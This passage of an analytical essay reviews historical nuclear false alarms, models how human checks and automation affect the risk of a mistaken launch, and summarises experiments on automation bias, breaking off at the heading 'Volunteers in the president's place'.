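NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its staff could not see the false missile counts they were sending to the other command posts.

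On 28 May a false report appeared at SAC for six seconds and vanished before anyone acted. The longest alarm came on 3 June, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

- At 2:26 a.m. in Washington, two submarine-launched missiles appeared on SAC's display, and the number quickly rose to 200. Within two minutes SAC told its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.
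- Six minutes after the first report, SAC's display changed to 2,020 missiles, this time supposedly detected by the northern radars.
- After twelve minutes, 200 missiles appeared at the Pentagon. The duty officer called a missile display conference, during which the screen changed to 220 long-range missiles that had all supposedly landed already.
- He then called a threat assessment conference, and NORAD confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first report, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

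Officers had suspected an error from the start, for three reasons given by Hart and Goldwater: no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different reports. The Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command had standing procedures for such a conference, and its airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

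NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. Engineers had added a program to catch a repeat of the error, but it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the failures further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still trusted the people who checked the computers' output, but he worried that repeated false alarms might lead them to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly questioned whether officers, who had coped well with bad data, would have recognised a genuine attack that arrived in the middle of it.

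The June failures may also be the source of a story that Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, told in his memoirs. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time and said other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the call came in November 1979, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated it to that month. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

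The June alarm fits the story better because of its hour and because the chip tended to produce twos. The timing of the November alarm is uncertain, since Forden puts its start shortly before nine in the morning and UPI (2019) puts it at three. The story is second-hand in either case. If it is accurate, the president's closest security adviser received the warning without being told that duty officers already doubted it.

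After the November 1979 false alarm, the Air Force set up a separate $16 million test facility so that nobody would test software on the live system. After the June 1980 false alarms, NORAD changed the format of its line checks and gave its staff a display of their outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. GAO blamed the June failures partly on a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings, a design problem that a better chip would not have solved. The exact cause remained slightly uncertain because, as Brown reported, NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. In 1985 GAO found that false reports "have not stopped".

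### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites falsely reported several American missile launches. The system's designers had tried to prevent such mistakes by having the satellites watch the missile fields at a shallow angle, near the planet's edge, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. American satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth. The shallow angle also usually weakens sunlight reflected from clouds or snow, because the light passes through more of the atmosphere. That night, however, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds. Forden suggests this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational about a year earlier.

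Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker that monitored the satellites. He later said he had refused to pass the alert to his superiors because nobody starts a war with only five missiles. His training had led him to expect a massive American strike, so he doubted a small one. He was right that the alarm was false, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

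Some historians, including Pavel Podvig, argue that later checks would probably have stopped a Soviet launch in 1983 even without Petrov's doubts. Petrov's job was to report warnings, and people far above him decided whether to launch missiles. His superiors would have had to accept the satellite data, and the country's leaders would then have had to order an attack. Ground radars would have detected nothing when real missiles should have come over the horizon. Forden adds that Soviet commanders may not have wanted to start a war because of a warning from a new and unusual system. In the popular version, however, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, reports that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped a Soviet launch.

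The sceptics have the better case for an alarm of five missiles, but their case is weaker for a larger one. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake. The politics of the time would have added to the danger. An American intelligence review found that Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking superiority, possibly in order to strike first. According to the public record, Petrov stopped the warning at an early human check, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had not.

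### January 1995: a research rocket near Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was the largest of its kind ever launched there and climbed to nearly 930 miles on a path that led away from Russia. Russian radar crews detected the rocket but misjudged its purpose. To them it resembled an American Trident missile, which could explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Notice of the launch had gone out beforehand but evidently did not prevent the alarm.

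The warning reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football" for the first time. This is the equipment a Russian president uses to review a threat and talk to military advisers. The 1995 alarm went further up the chain of command than the American ones, which had not involved a president.

Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. He also argues that the equipment in front of Yeltsin must have indicated that no attack was under way, because Russia still had enough satellites to monitor the American missile fields around the clock, and they would have detected no launches. These claims are hard to reconcile unless "poised" means only that the system for ordering an attack had been switched on. Forden infers the second claim from satellite coverage, since no transcript of Yeltsin's conversations is public. It still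 suggests that much depended on the satellites, because without them Russia would have had only the radar report.

### Which checks caught the error?

| False alarm | Length | Second sensor | Procedure | Personal judgement | Political context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, simulated attack | 6 to 8 minutes | Decisive: satellites and radars detected nothing | A conference compared the evidence | Officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute | Strained relations, no direct confrontation |
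| June 1980, faulty chip | 32 minutes, then 17 | Decisive: no sensor had detected a launch | Conferences confirmed the error, but one also sent up a command plane | Officers saw that the numbers made no sense | Strained relations, no direct confrontation |
| September 1983, sunlight | Unknown, probably under 10 minutes | No known role | The warning had to pass an officer first | Decisive on the public account | Made an attack easier to believe |
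| January 1995, research rocket | Unknown, probably under 10 minutes | Probably decisive: satellites should have detected no American launches | Advance notice failed to prevent the alarm | Unknown | Probably helped, as the Cold War was over |

Forden applies his two short estimates to all four alarms, but the June 1980 conference lasted much longer, so the estimates may cover only the period of real doubt.

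Brown credited "human safeguards" with containing the American alarms, and people did make the decisive judgements. They could do so because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. In November 1979, an equally sensible officer with only NORAD's processed picture would have seen what looked like a real attack. Petrov is the exception, since he seems to have relied mostly on what he thought a real war would look like. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably people reject a machine's report when they have no independent evidence, because one officer's success is weak evidence of that.

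### How close did they come?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, but people had recognised it, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber flew an attack mission. Auditors were more concerned, writing in 1981 that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, GAO said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

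Part of this disagreement is about what "close" means. Hart and Goldwater counted the many steps left before a launch. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, asks how those steps would have worked in worse circumstances. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials might have launched bombers, or gone further, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political dispute. The first coincidence is easy to imagine, because a Soviet launch had set off the alarm of March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed. Had the two happened together, satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens filled with false ones.

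A false alarm could also have spread from one side to the other. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect American bombers getting ready and raise their own alert. One official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Blair also argued that once launch under attack became an established option in the war plans in the late 1970s, it weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

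The record is also incomplete and probably omits some alarms. The public did not learn of the six-second failure of May 1980 until 2012, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained almost unknown for many years. Blair reported that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. No counts like Hart and Goldwater's have been published for the Soviet Union or Russia, so the two famous cases there could be the worst of many or nearly the only ones.

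The main uncertainty is how reliable the checks are, and even a complete list of false alarms would not resolve it, because none of these alarms ended in a launch. Very reliable checks would be expected to stop all four threat assessment conferences from leading to a missile attack conference, but much less reliable checks could easily have done so too. Estimates of the yearly risk therefore depend on assumptions about how often each remaining check would fail, and these cases provide very little evidence on that.

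## Does more automation make a mistaken launch more or less likely?

Automation could make a mistaken launch more or less likely, depending on whether it removes fewer or more false alarms than the people it replaces would have caught. No public data show which would happen in a real warning system. But simple arithmetic shows which quantities matter most, and how a machine that makes far fewer mistakes than its predecessor could still raise the risk of war.

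### Why almost every serious alarm is false

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the sensors are. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of an attack given that an alarm has sounded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system produces two serious false alarms a year, a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. Over 1,000 years it will produce about 2,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones. About 1 alarm in 2,000 is therefore real, even though the system detects almost every attack.

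Detecting every real attack would hardly change this result, because false alarms would still outnumber real ones by 2,000 to one. Cutting false alarms tenfold would help much more, but still only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. Crews could reasonably trust the improved system more than the old one, but they would still need to doubt nearly every serious alarm.

Confirmation by a second sensor changes the odds more. Suppose the second sensor confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and, by coincidence, 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms. A confirmed alarm then has about a 1 in 20 chance of being real. Unrelated errors in radars and satellites should coincide much less often than that, so in practice a confirmed alarm should be more likely to be real. But if a common fault made both sensors wrong together, the second would add no information.

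The same alarm is more credible to leaders who already expect an attack. Suppose they put the chance of one at 1 per cent on a particular day of a crisis. If there are two false alarms a year, or about 0.0055 a day, an alarm that day would have about a 64 per cent chance of being real, even though the sensors are no more reliable than before. This reasoning is sound if the leaders' estimate is right, but if they have misread the other side and the danger is no greater than in peacetime, they will take seriously an alarm that is almost certainly false.

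NORAD seems to have built a version of this reasoning into its procedures. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD gave roughly equal weight to satellites, ground radars and intelligence about the adversary. Positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence report of an attack. In a tense period, intelligence pointing towards war could therefore take the place of a second sensor.

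### What happens when a check disappears

Suppose a serious false alarm must get past three human checks to cause a launch, and each check stops nine out of ten of the false alarms that reach it. One in 1,000 would get past all three, so with two serious false alarms a year, a mistaken launch would occur once in 500 years on average. The table shows how that figure changes. All the numbers are illustrative, and the last column assumes that launches would occur at random at the average rate.

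| Arrangement | Serious false alarms a year | Average time to a mistaken launch | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks, each stopping nine in ten | 2 | 500 years | 10% |
| One check removed | 2 | 50 years | 63% |
| One check removed, tenfold fewer false alarms | 0.2 | 500 years | 10% |
| The same, but one remaining check stops only half | 0.2 | 100 years | 39% |
| All three checks kept, tenfold fewer false alarms | 0.2 | 5,000 years | 1% |

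If human checks stop nine false alarms in ten, removing them makes a mistaken launch ten times as likely, so the new software must cut false alarms tenfold to keep the risk the same. If the checks stop 99 in 100, the software must cut false alarms a hundredfold.

The fourth row is the most troubling because a mistaken launch is five times as likely as it was with the old system, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. The people who remain trust the software because it makes fewer mistakes, and one of them now catches only half the errors that get through. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Officials would have trouble noticing the increased risk, because the figure they can observe, the number of serious false alarms, would have fallen from two a year to one every five years.

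The last row is the best case for automation. If the software only filters readings and every human check remains as good as before, the risk falls tenfold. Much of the disagreement about AI in early warning is over whether people would stay as vigilant.

### Checks that fail together

These calculations multiply the failure rates of the checks, which is valid only if the checks fail independently. If whatever fools the first check also makes the second more likely to fail, the true risk is higher. Suppose 1 false alarm in 100 is convincing enough to get past all three checks, and the checks catch the rest at the same rates as before. A mistaken launch would then occur about once in 45 years instead of once in 500. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would lengthen the interval only to about 50 years, because the convincing alarms would get past that check too.

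Testing each check separately would probably not reveal the problem, because the danger comes from the rare cases when all of them fail at once. In this example, each check would stop 89 per cent of false alarms instead of 90 per cent, a difference that few tests could detect.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) shows how much protection independent sensors can give. Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant studying operations research, compared two launch policies. Under launch on warning, as she defined it, the president could fire after one type of sensor reported an attack. Under launch under attack, both satellites and radars had to report it. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 included six threat assessment conferences, nearly one a year, so she estimated that the average wait for an accidental war under launch on warning would be at least about a year. It could be longer because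 the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

Under a launch-under-attack policy, a mistaken launch would require two false alarms on different types of sensor to show roughly the same launch sites and targets. The alarms would also have to overlap for at least three minutes, which was her estimate of the time needed to carry out the launch order. She concluded that an accidental war was "not very probable" under this policy.

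If satellites and radars each produced one serious false alarm a year, and each alarm lasted ten minutes, a rough calculation suggests that a satellite alarm and a radar alarm would overlap by chance for at least three minutes about once in 37,500 years. With ten such alarms a year from each type of sensor, this would happen about once in 375 years, because the rate of overlaps is proportional to the product of the two alarm rates. Reducing false alarms on both types of sensor would therefore make chance overlaps much rarer, as long as the errors were independent.

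Several past alarms did not depend on two unrelated faults, including those set off by a simulated attack in November 1979 and by real Soviet missiles in March 1980.

Automation could make such shared failures more common. One program might sort the sensor readings, score the threat and write the summary that a commander reads. An error in the first step could then affect the other two, even if an organisation chart showed them as separate. Two programs from different companies might also make similar mistakes if engineers had trained them on the same simulated attacks. A second satellite does not necessarily solve the problem. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, the regional warning system earned its top rating only when two infrared satellites could view the whole area from different angles. Two views help operators locate a missile, but both satellites detect heat and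 may send their data through the same ground equipment.

### What the published estimates assume

Researchers have tried to replace such invented numbers with real ones, and their results seem to differ widely, partly because they cover different lengths of time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* points out that "the probability of a nuclear war" means nothing without a stated period. An estimate per crisis can sound far more alarming than one per year even if both imply the same long-term danger.

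In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated that under a policy of launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis. They used a mathematical model of the steps from warning to launch and NORAD's data on false alarms. They argued that missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time for a decision unless a country adopted launch on warning, and they saw evidence that both superpowers expected to have to do so in a serious crisis.

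The 50 per cent figure is a chance per crisis, and it applies only if the launch policy is already in place. It also depends on the assumption that people perform poorly with so little time. Wallace told Peace Magazine in 1986 that leaders might have less than a minute and that under those conditions "a human being performs no better than a computer". If he was right, automation would add little danger in a crisis, because human checks would already be ineffective, but it could still add danger in calmer times, when people have longer to think.

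The estimated risk also depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. In an earlier model, Sennott and Crissey counted every missile display conference about a possible threat, of which NORAD held between 43 and 255 a year. They assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve. Marsh objected that this did not match NORAD's definition or its decision process. She counted only alarms that led to a threat assessment conference, of which there were two a year from 1978 to 1980 and none in the other four years. She attributed the growing number of lower-level conferences partly to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to hold them. Her definition suits peacetime better than a crisis, when a minor alarm that nobody can explain could be much more dangerous.

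Barrett and colleagues took account of this difference in their estimate of the yearly risk that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Where any one of several events would be enough, the model adds their rates. Where several conditions must occur together, it multiplies the rate of the first event by the probabilities of the others. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, each time choosing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range. The preprint of June 2013 gives the main assumptions:

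- The chance that a US-Russian crisis begins in a given year is between zero and 6 per cent, and most likely 2 per cent. The last figure treats the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
- Both countries have false alarms at the rates that NORAD recorded from 1977 to 1983, and the Russian warning system works much like the American one.
- In calm periods, two types of sensor must agree before leaders consider a launch. In a crisis, one unresolved alarm can be enough.
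- Leaders might decide to wait out the apparent attack. Since nobody has ever launched in response to a false alarm, the model estimates the chance from the small number of past cases in which somebody could have.

| | Average yearly probability | Median yearly probability | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

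The averages are well above the medians because a few combinations of inputs produce very high risks. The first row ranges from one launch in 5,000 years to one in about 14. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number. They think some inputs are probably too high, including the chance of a crisis, which they based mostly on the Cold War. The model also leaves out many ways a system could fail, which would make the total too low.

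The two sets of results are similar when both are expressed as yearly risks. Multiplying a 50 per cent risk per crisis by a 2 per cent chance of a crisis each year gives a yearly risk of 1 per cent, about the same as the average in the second row. However, Wallace and his co-authors were estimating the chance of a dangerous alarm rather than of a launch. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because Barrett and colleagues reused part of the earlier model and much of the same NORAD data.

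Other estimates cover more than false alarms. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50 per cent, counting accidents as well as escalation from crises and conventional wars. Spread evenly, that is slightly more than 1 per cent a year. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, put the risk of a US-Russian nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. If these figures are right, false alarms can account for only part of that 1 per cent, and the 2 per cent average in the table's first row is too high.

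The absence of a nuclear war does little to settle the question. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch are statistically compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 8 per cent. A system that produced a mistaken launch once in 50 years on average would have about a 48 per cent chance of going 37 years without one, compared with 93 per cent for a system that did so once in 500 years. A 37-year record without a mistaken launch is therefore only about twice as likely with the safer system.

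None of these models estimates what modern AI would do, but one result from Barrett and colleagues is relevant. When they reduced the number of false alarms in their model, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion, because they had assumed that a check with no known failures becomes more trustworthy each time it works. In the simplest version of that rule, a check that has worked n times without failing has an estimated failure rate of 1/(n + 2), which is about 3 per cent after 30 alarms but 20 per cent after three. Fewer alarms therefore provide less evidence that a check works, although they do not make the check itself worse. A warning system that seldom gave false alarms would be safer in one respect, but its users would know much less about what would happen when one occurred.

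### What machine learning could improve

Machine learning could reduce the number of false alarms that enter the decision loop by recognising false missile tracks and matching heat signatures more accurately. According to Marsh, NORAD kept tracking missile tests even after intelligence had identified them as tests, and added every detection to its permanent record. Engineers can train software on such records to recognise missiles from different angles and distances, and to identify natural events that resemble them.

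Software that spots faulty sensors could be especially valuable because, as Agahi notes, technical failures caused several past alarms. The benefit would be greatest in a crisis. According to Blair's research, which Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage and was prepared to treat it as a sign of attack if nuclear tensions were high. Quickly and correctly diagnosing an ordinary breakdown could prevent that mistake, but a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse.

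Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They expect that careful use of automation in nuclear weapons operations could also reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. However, engineers can learn from huge numbers of ordinary airline flights, while they may never see how a nuclear warning system performs in a real attack.

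The three minutes or so that faster software might save could make a large difference, even if the number of false alarms stayed the same. Barrett and colleagues assume that the share of alarms still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average number of minutes needed to explain one and e is about 2.72. If an average alarm takes two minutes to explain, about 14 per cent would remain unexplained after four minutes and only 3 per cent after seven.

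Their model provides some further support. In one version, both countries keep their missile submarines so far from each other's coasts that a submarine missile takes as long to arrive as a land-based one. This lowers the median yearly risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, the same change lowers it from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent. The number of false alarms stays the same, and the whole reduction comes from having more time to resolve them.

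Software could not give leaders as much time as moving the submarines would, because it could shorten the processing and the conferences but not the time a missile takes to rise into a radar's view. In Marsh's timings, a second type of sensor detects a submarine missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, depending mostly on its path. An American president would have to order a response within about nine minutes, so in Marsh's worst case the confirmation comes too late, however fast the computers are.

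### Where the gains could disappear

Records of missile tests help software to recognise a missile, but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, in which hundreds of missiles might rise at once and explosions might disrupt the sensors. Engineers can simulate an attack, but the software would learn their assumptions about how a war would begin. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software missed fewer than 1 attack in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 realistic and independent trials without a miss. Simulations can supply that many trials, but nobody can confirm that they are realistic.

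The sensors also do not record everything that matters. Agahi argues that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation that an AI system may lack. Petrov made this kind of judgement in September 1983, when he doubted the alarm because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. But if political information were added to the software, existing fears of an attack could again raise the score of an ambiguous reading.

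Another weakness of automation, which Horowitz and colleagues call brittleness, is that it can work well in predictable settings and then fail badly when something new happens. Systems that follow fixed rules fail because no engineer wrote a rule for the new case, while machine-learning systems fail because their training examples did not include it. For example, software trained on Soviet satellite readings from before September 1983 might have had no examples resembling the sunlight that caused that month's false alarm. More training data would reduce the problem, but a new combination of conditions could still occur. If every command post used the same software, they could all make the same error at once.

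Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. AI has advanced greatly since then, so that judgement needs updating. But better general-purpose models do not provide the missing records of nuclear attacks, and high scores on other tasks are weak evidence that a model would be reliable in nuclear operations.

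Even a clear technical improvement might not reduce false alarms. Any warning system must set a threshold for how much evidence triggers an alarm, and raising it means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Marsh wrote that commanders could not reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which is true if the information and the software stay the same. Better software can reduce both, but officials then have to choose how much to reduce each. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) describes the same choice in intelligence work, where analysts must balance false alerts against missed ones and also leave enough time for a response.

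Suppose that new software could cut false alarms from two a year to one every five years and still detect 99 per cent of attacks. Officials who feared a surprise attack might instead set it to detect 99.9 per cent and accept two false alarms a year. The software would be better, but a mistaken launch would be as likely as before. The regional warning rules that Hayes examines class a missed launch as a "mission failure", whereas a false report requires a cancellation message and a voice report. This suggests that an organisation may fear missing a launch more than reporting a false one. The standards for warning of an attack on the United States are stricter, but the operators must still satisfy leaders who want to be certain of detecting a real attack.

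Software's confidence scores could also mislead people. Engineers often train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on similar numbers of each kind. A classifier trained on equal numbers of real launches and false signals might report a 99 per cent chance that a reading is real. That score may be accurate for the training data, but among the alarms in the earlier example, of which only 1 in 2,000 is real, the same evidence would imply a chance of only about 5 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know how rare attacks are, but nobody knows that figure, and it changes during a crisis.

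An officer who saw only "99 per cent" could not tell which assumption the figure depended on. Horowitz and colleagues warn that poorly designed automation could make warning systems opaque to their users. An opaque result is harder to question, and the crew who are supposed to confirm it cannot tell whether the software relied on the same readings they did.

The last objection concerns what governments would do with any time they saved. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that scholars disagree about the effects of automation. Some expect faster and more accurate warning to give leaders more time to consider a response, while others fear that machines will act so fast that a conflict escalates before people can intervene. Both could be right about different systems. A mistaken launch becomes less likely if procedures reserve the extra minutes for checking the alarm, but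 the president has no more time than before if commanders use those minutes to launch missiles sooner.

Wallace doubted that a few minutes would make much difference, since he thought people could not make careful judgements even in ten. That may be true of deciding whether to fight a nuclear war, but resolving a false alarm is often simpler. In November 1979, officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute by comparing two sets of data. A few minutes reserved for checking could help a great deal if the people on duty had an independent source to check. But governments that fear losing their weapons in a first strike have the strongest motive to automate, and they would probably be the most likely to use those minutes to launch faster instead.

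## How well do people overrule a machine that is wrong?

A human check might stop nine false alarms in ten or only half of them, depending largely on how people treat a machine's output. Researchers have studied this with members of the public, army cadets and volunteers playing the president. Nobody has published such an experiment from a working nuclear warning centre, so part of the evidence comes from accidents and near misses elsewhere in the armed forces.

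### Two ways to trust a machine too much

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or errors of omission (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, as an officer in a warning centre would by accepting a false missile track. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, as the officer would by assuming that a faulty sensor was healthy because the fault-detection software had flagged nothing. An officer could make both errors at once, accepting a false track and missing the sensor fault that would have been the best reason to doubt it.

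People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Crews therefore need to match their trust to the machine's reliability rather than simply doubt it. This is difficult when the machine is very reliable in ordinary conditions but unreliable in rare ones.

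Automation bias is worse when the machine has a good record. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who checks a hundred outputs and finds them all correct comes to think that checking is a waste of time. The old American warning system gave its crews plenty of practice at doubting it, and they would lose that practice with a much better system.

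Time pressure adds to the problem because checking takes longer than agreeing. So does opacity, but explaining an output does not always help. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people verify the output themselves work better.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

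Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

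In most rounds, people then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, people received no advice and their first answer stood.

People with slightly more than the least background in AI relied on it most, where background combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. They had a 25 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short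 introductory course on AI could make them trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

These percentages measure how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they are not rates of automation bias. Changing an answer was often sensible, because on average people got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. People who did well in practice were less willing to switch. With AI advice, those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

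Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful observer could see the right answer.

| | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
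| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted for age, sex, skill and views of AI) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make a mistake by following the AI, which is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons on AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, although practice scores did not predict automation bias in the statistical model. The cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those invited, and they answered three years after the civilians.

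The last row probably overstates how much good advice both groups rejected. The paper describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the table seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. If 702 civilians did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the table includes 1,592. People who were already right had no reason to switch, yet would count as having rejected good advice. Nor could anyone switch to the AI's wrong answer if they had already chosen it, so the share of correct answers that bad advice overturned was probably higher than 18 and 8 per cent.

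Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the difference hardly affected the young civilians. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, and any software used in a nuclear warning centre would presumably have been tested extensively. But that trust gives little protection if the system fails in conditions its testers never thought of.

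The advice was also easier to check than most warnings would be. The researchers' calculation left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice by looking. An officer who sees only a processed missile track is in much the same position as someone in those rounds. The experiment did not measure errors of omission either, because people could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

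Chatbots may encourage more reliance than a simple label of "friend" or "enemy", because they supply fluent reasons. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Users followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Warning crews have far more training than ordinary users, so the effect on them may be smaller. But if it affects them at all, evidence that a machine is wrong would not always be enough to make them overrule it.

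### When the procedure favours the machine

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An automated decision aid made the first error, and people's established practice of relying on the automated settings made that error harder to stop.

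The Patriot case suggests that automation bias can come from an organisation as well as from individual psychology. A crew could follow its procedures exactly and still fire at a friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about AI generally. If personnel are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the results could be bad even if no operator is biased. Training individuals to be sceptical would do little to prevent this.

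Air-defence crews also have a strong reason to accept a warning. If a track really is an incoming missile, waiting could get them or the troops they protect killed, and they have very little time to find out. Launch on warning presents leaders with a similar choice on a far larger scale. But a Patriot crew can fire within moments of a detection, whereas a nuclear warning passes through several command posts. The extra posts help only if staff there are required to look for errors. In June 1980, a command plane instead took off, as procedure required, after NORAD had dismissed the alarm.

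### Volunteers in the president's place

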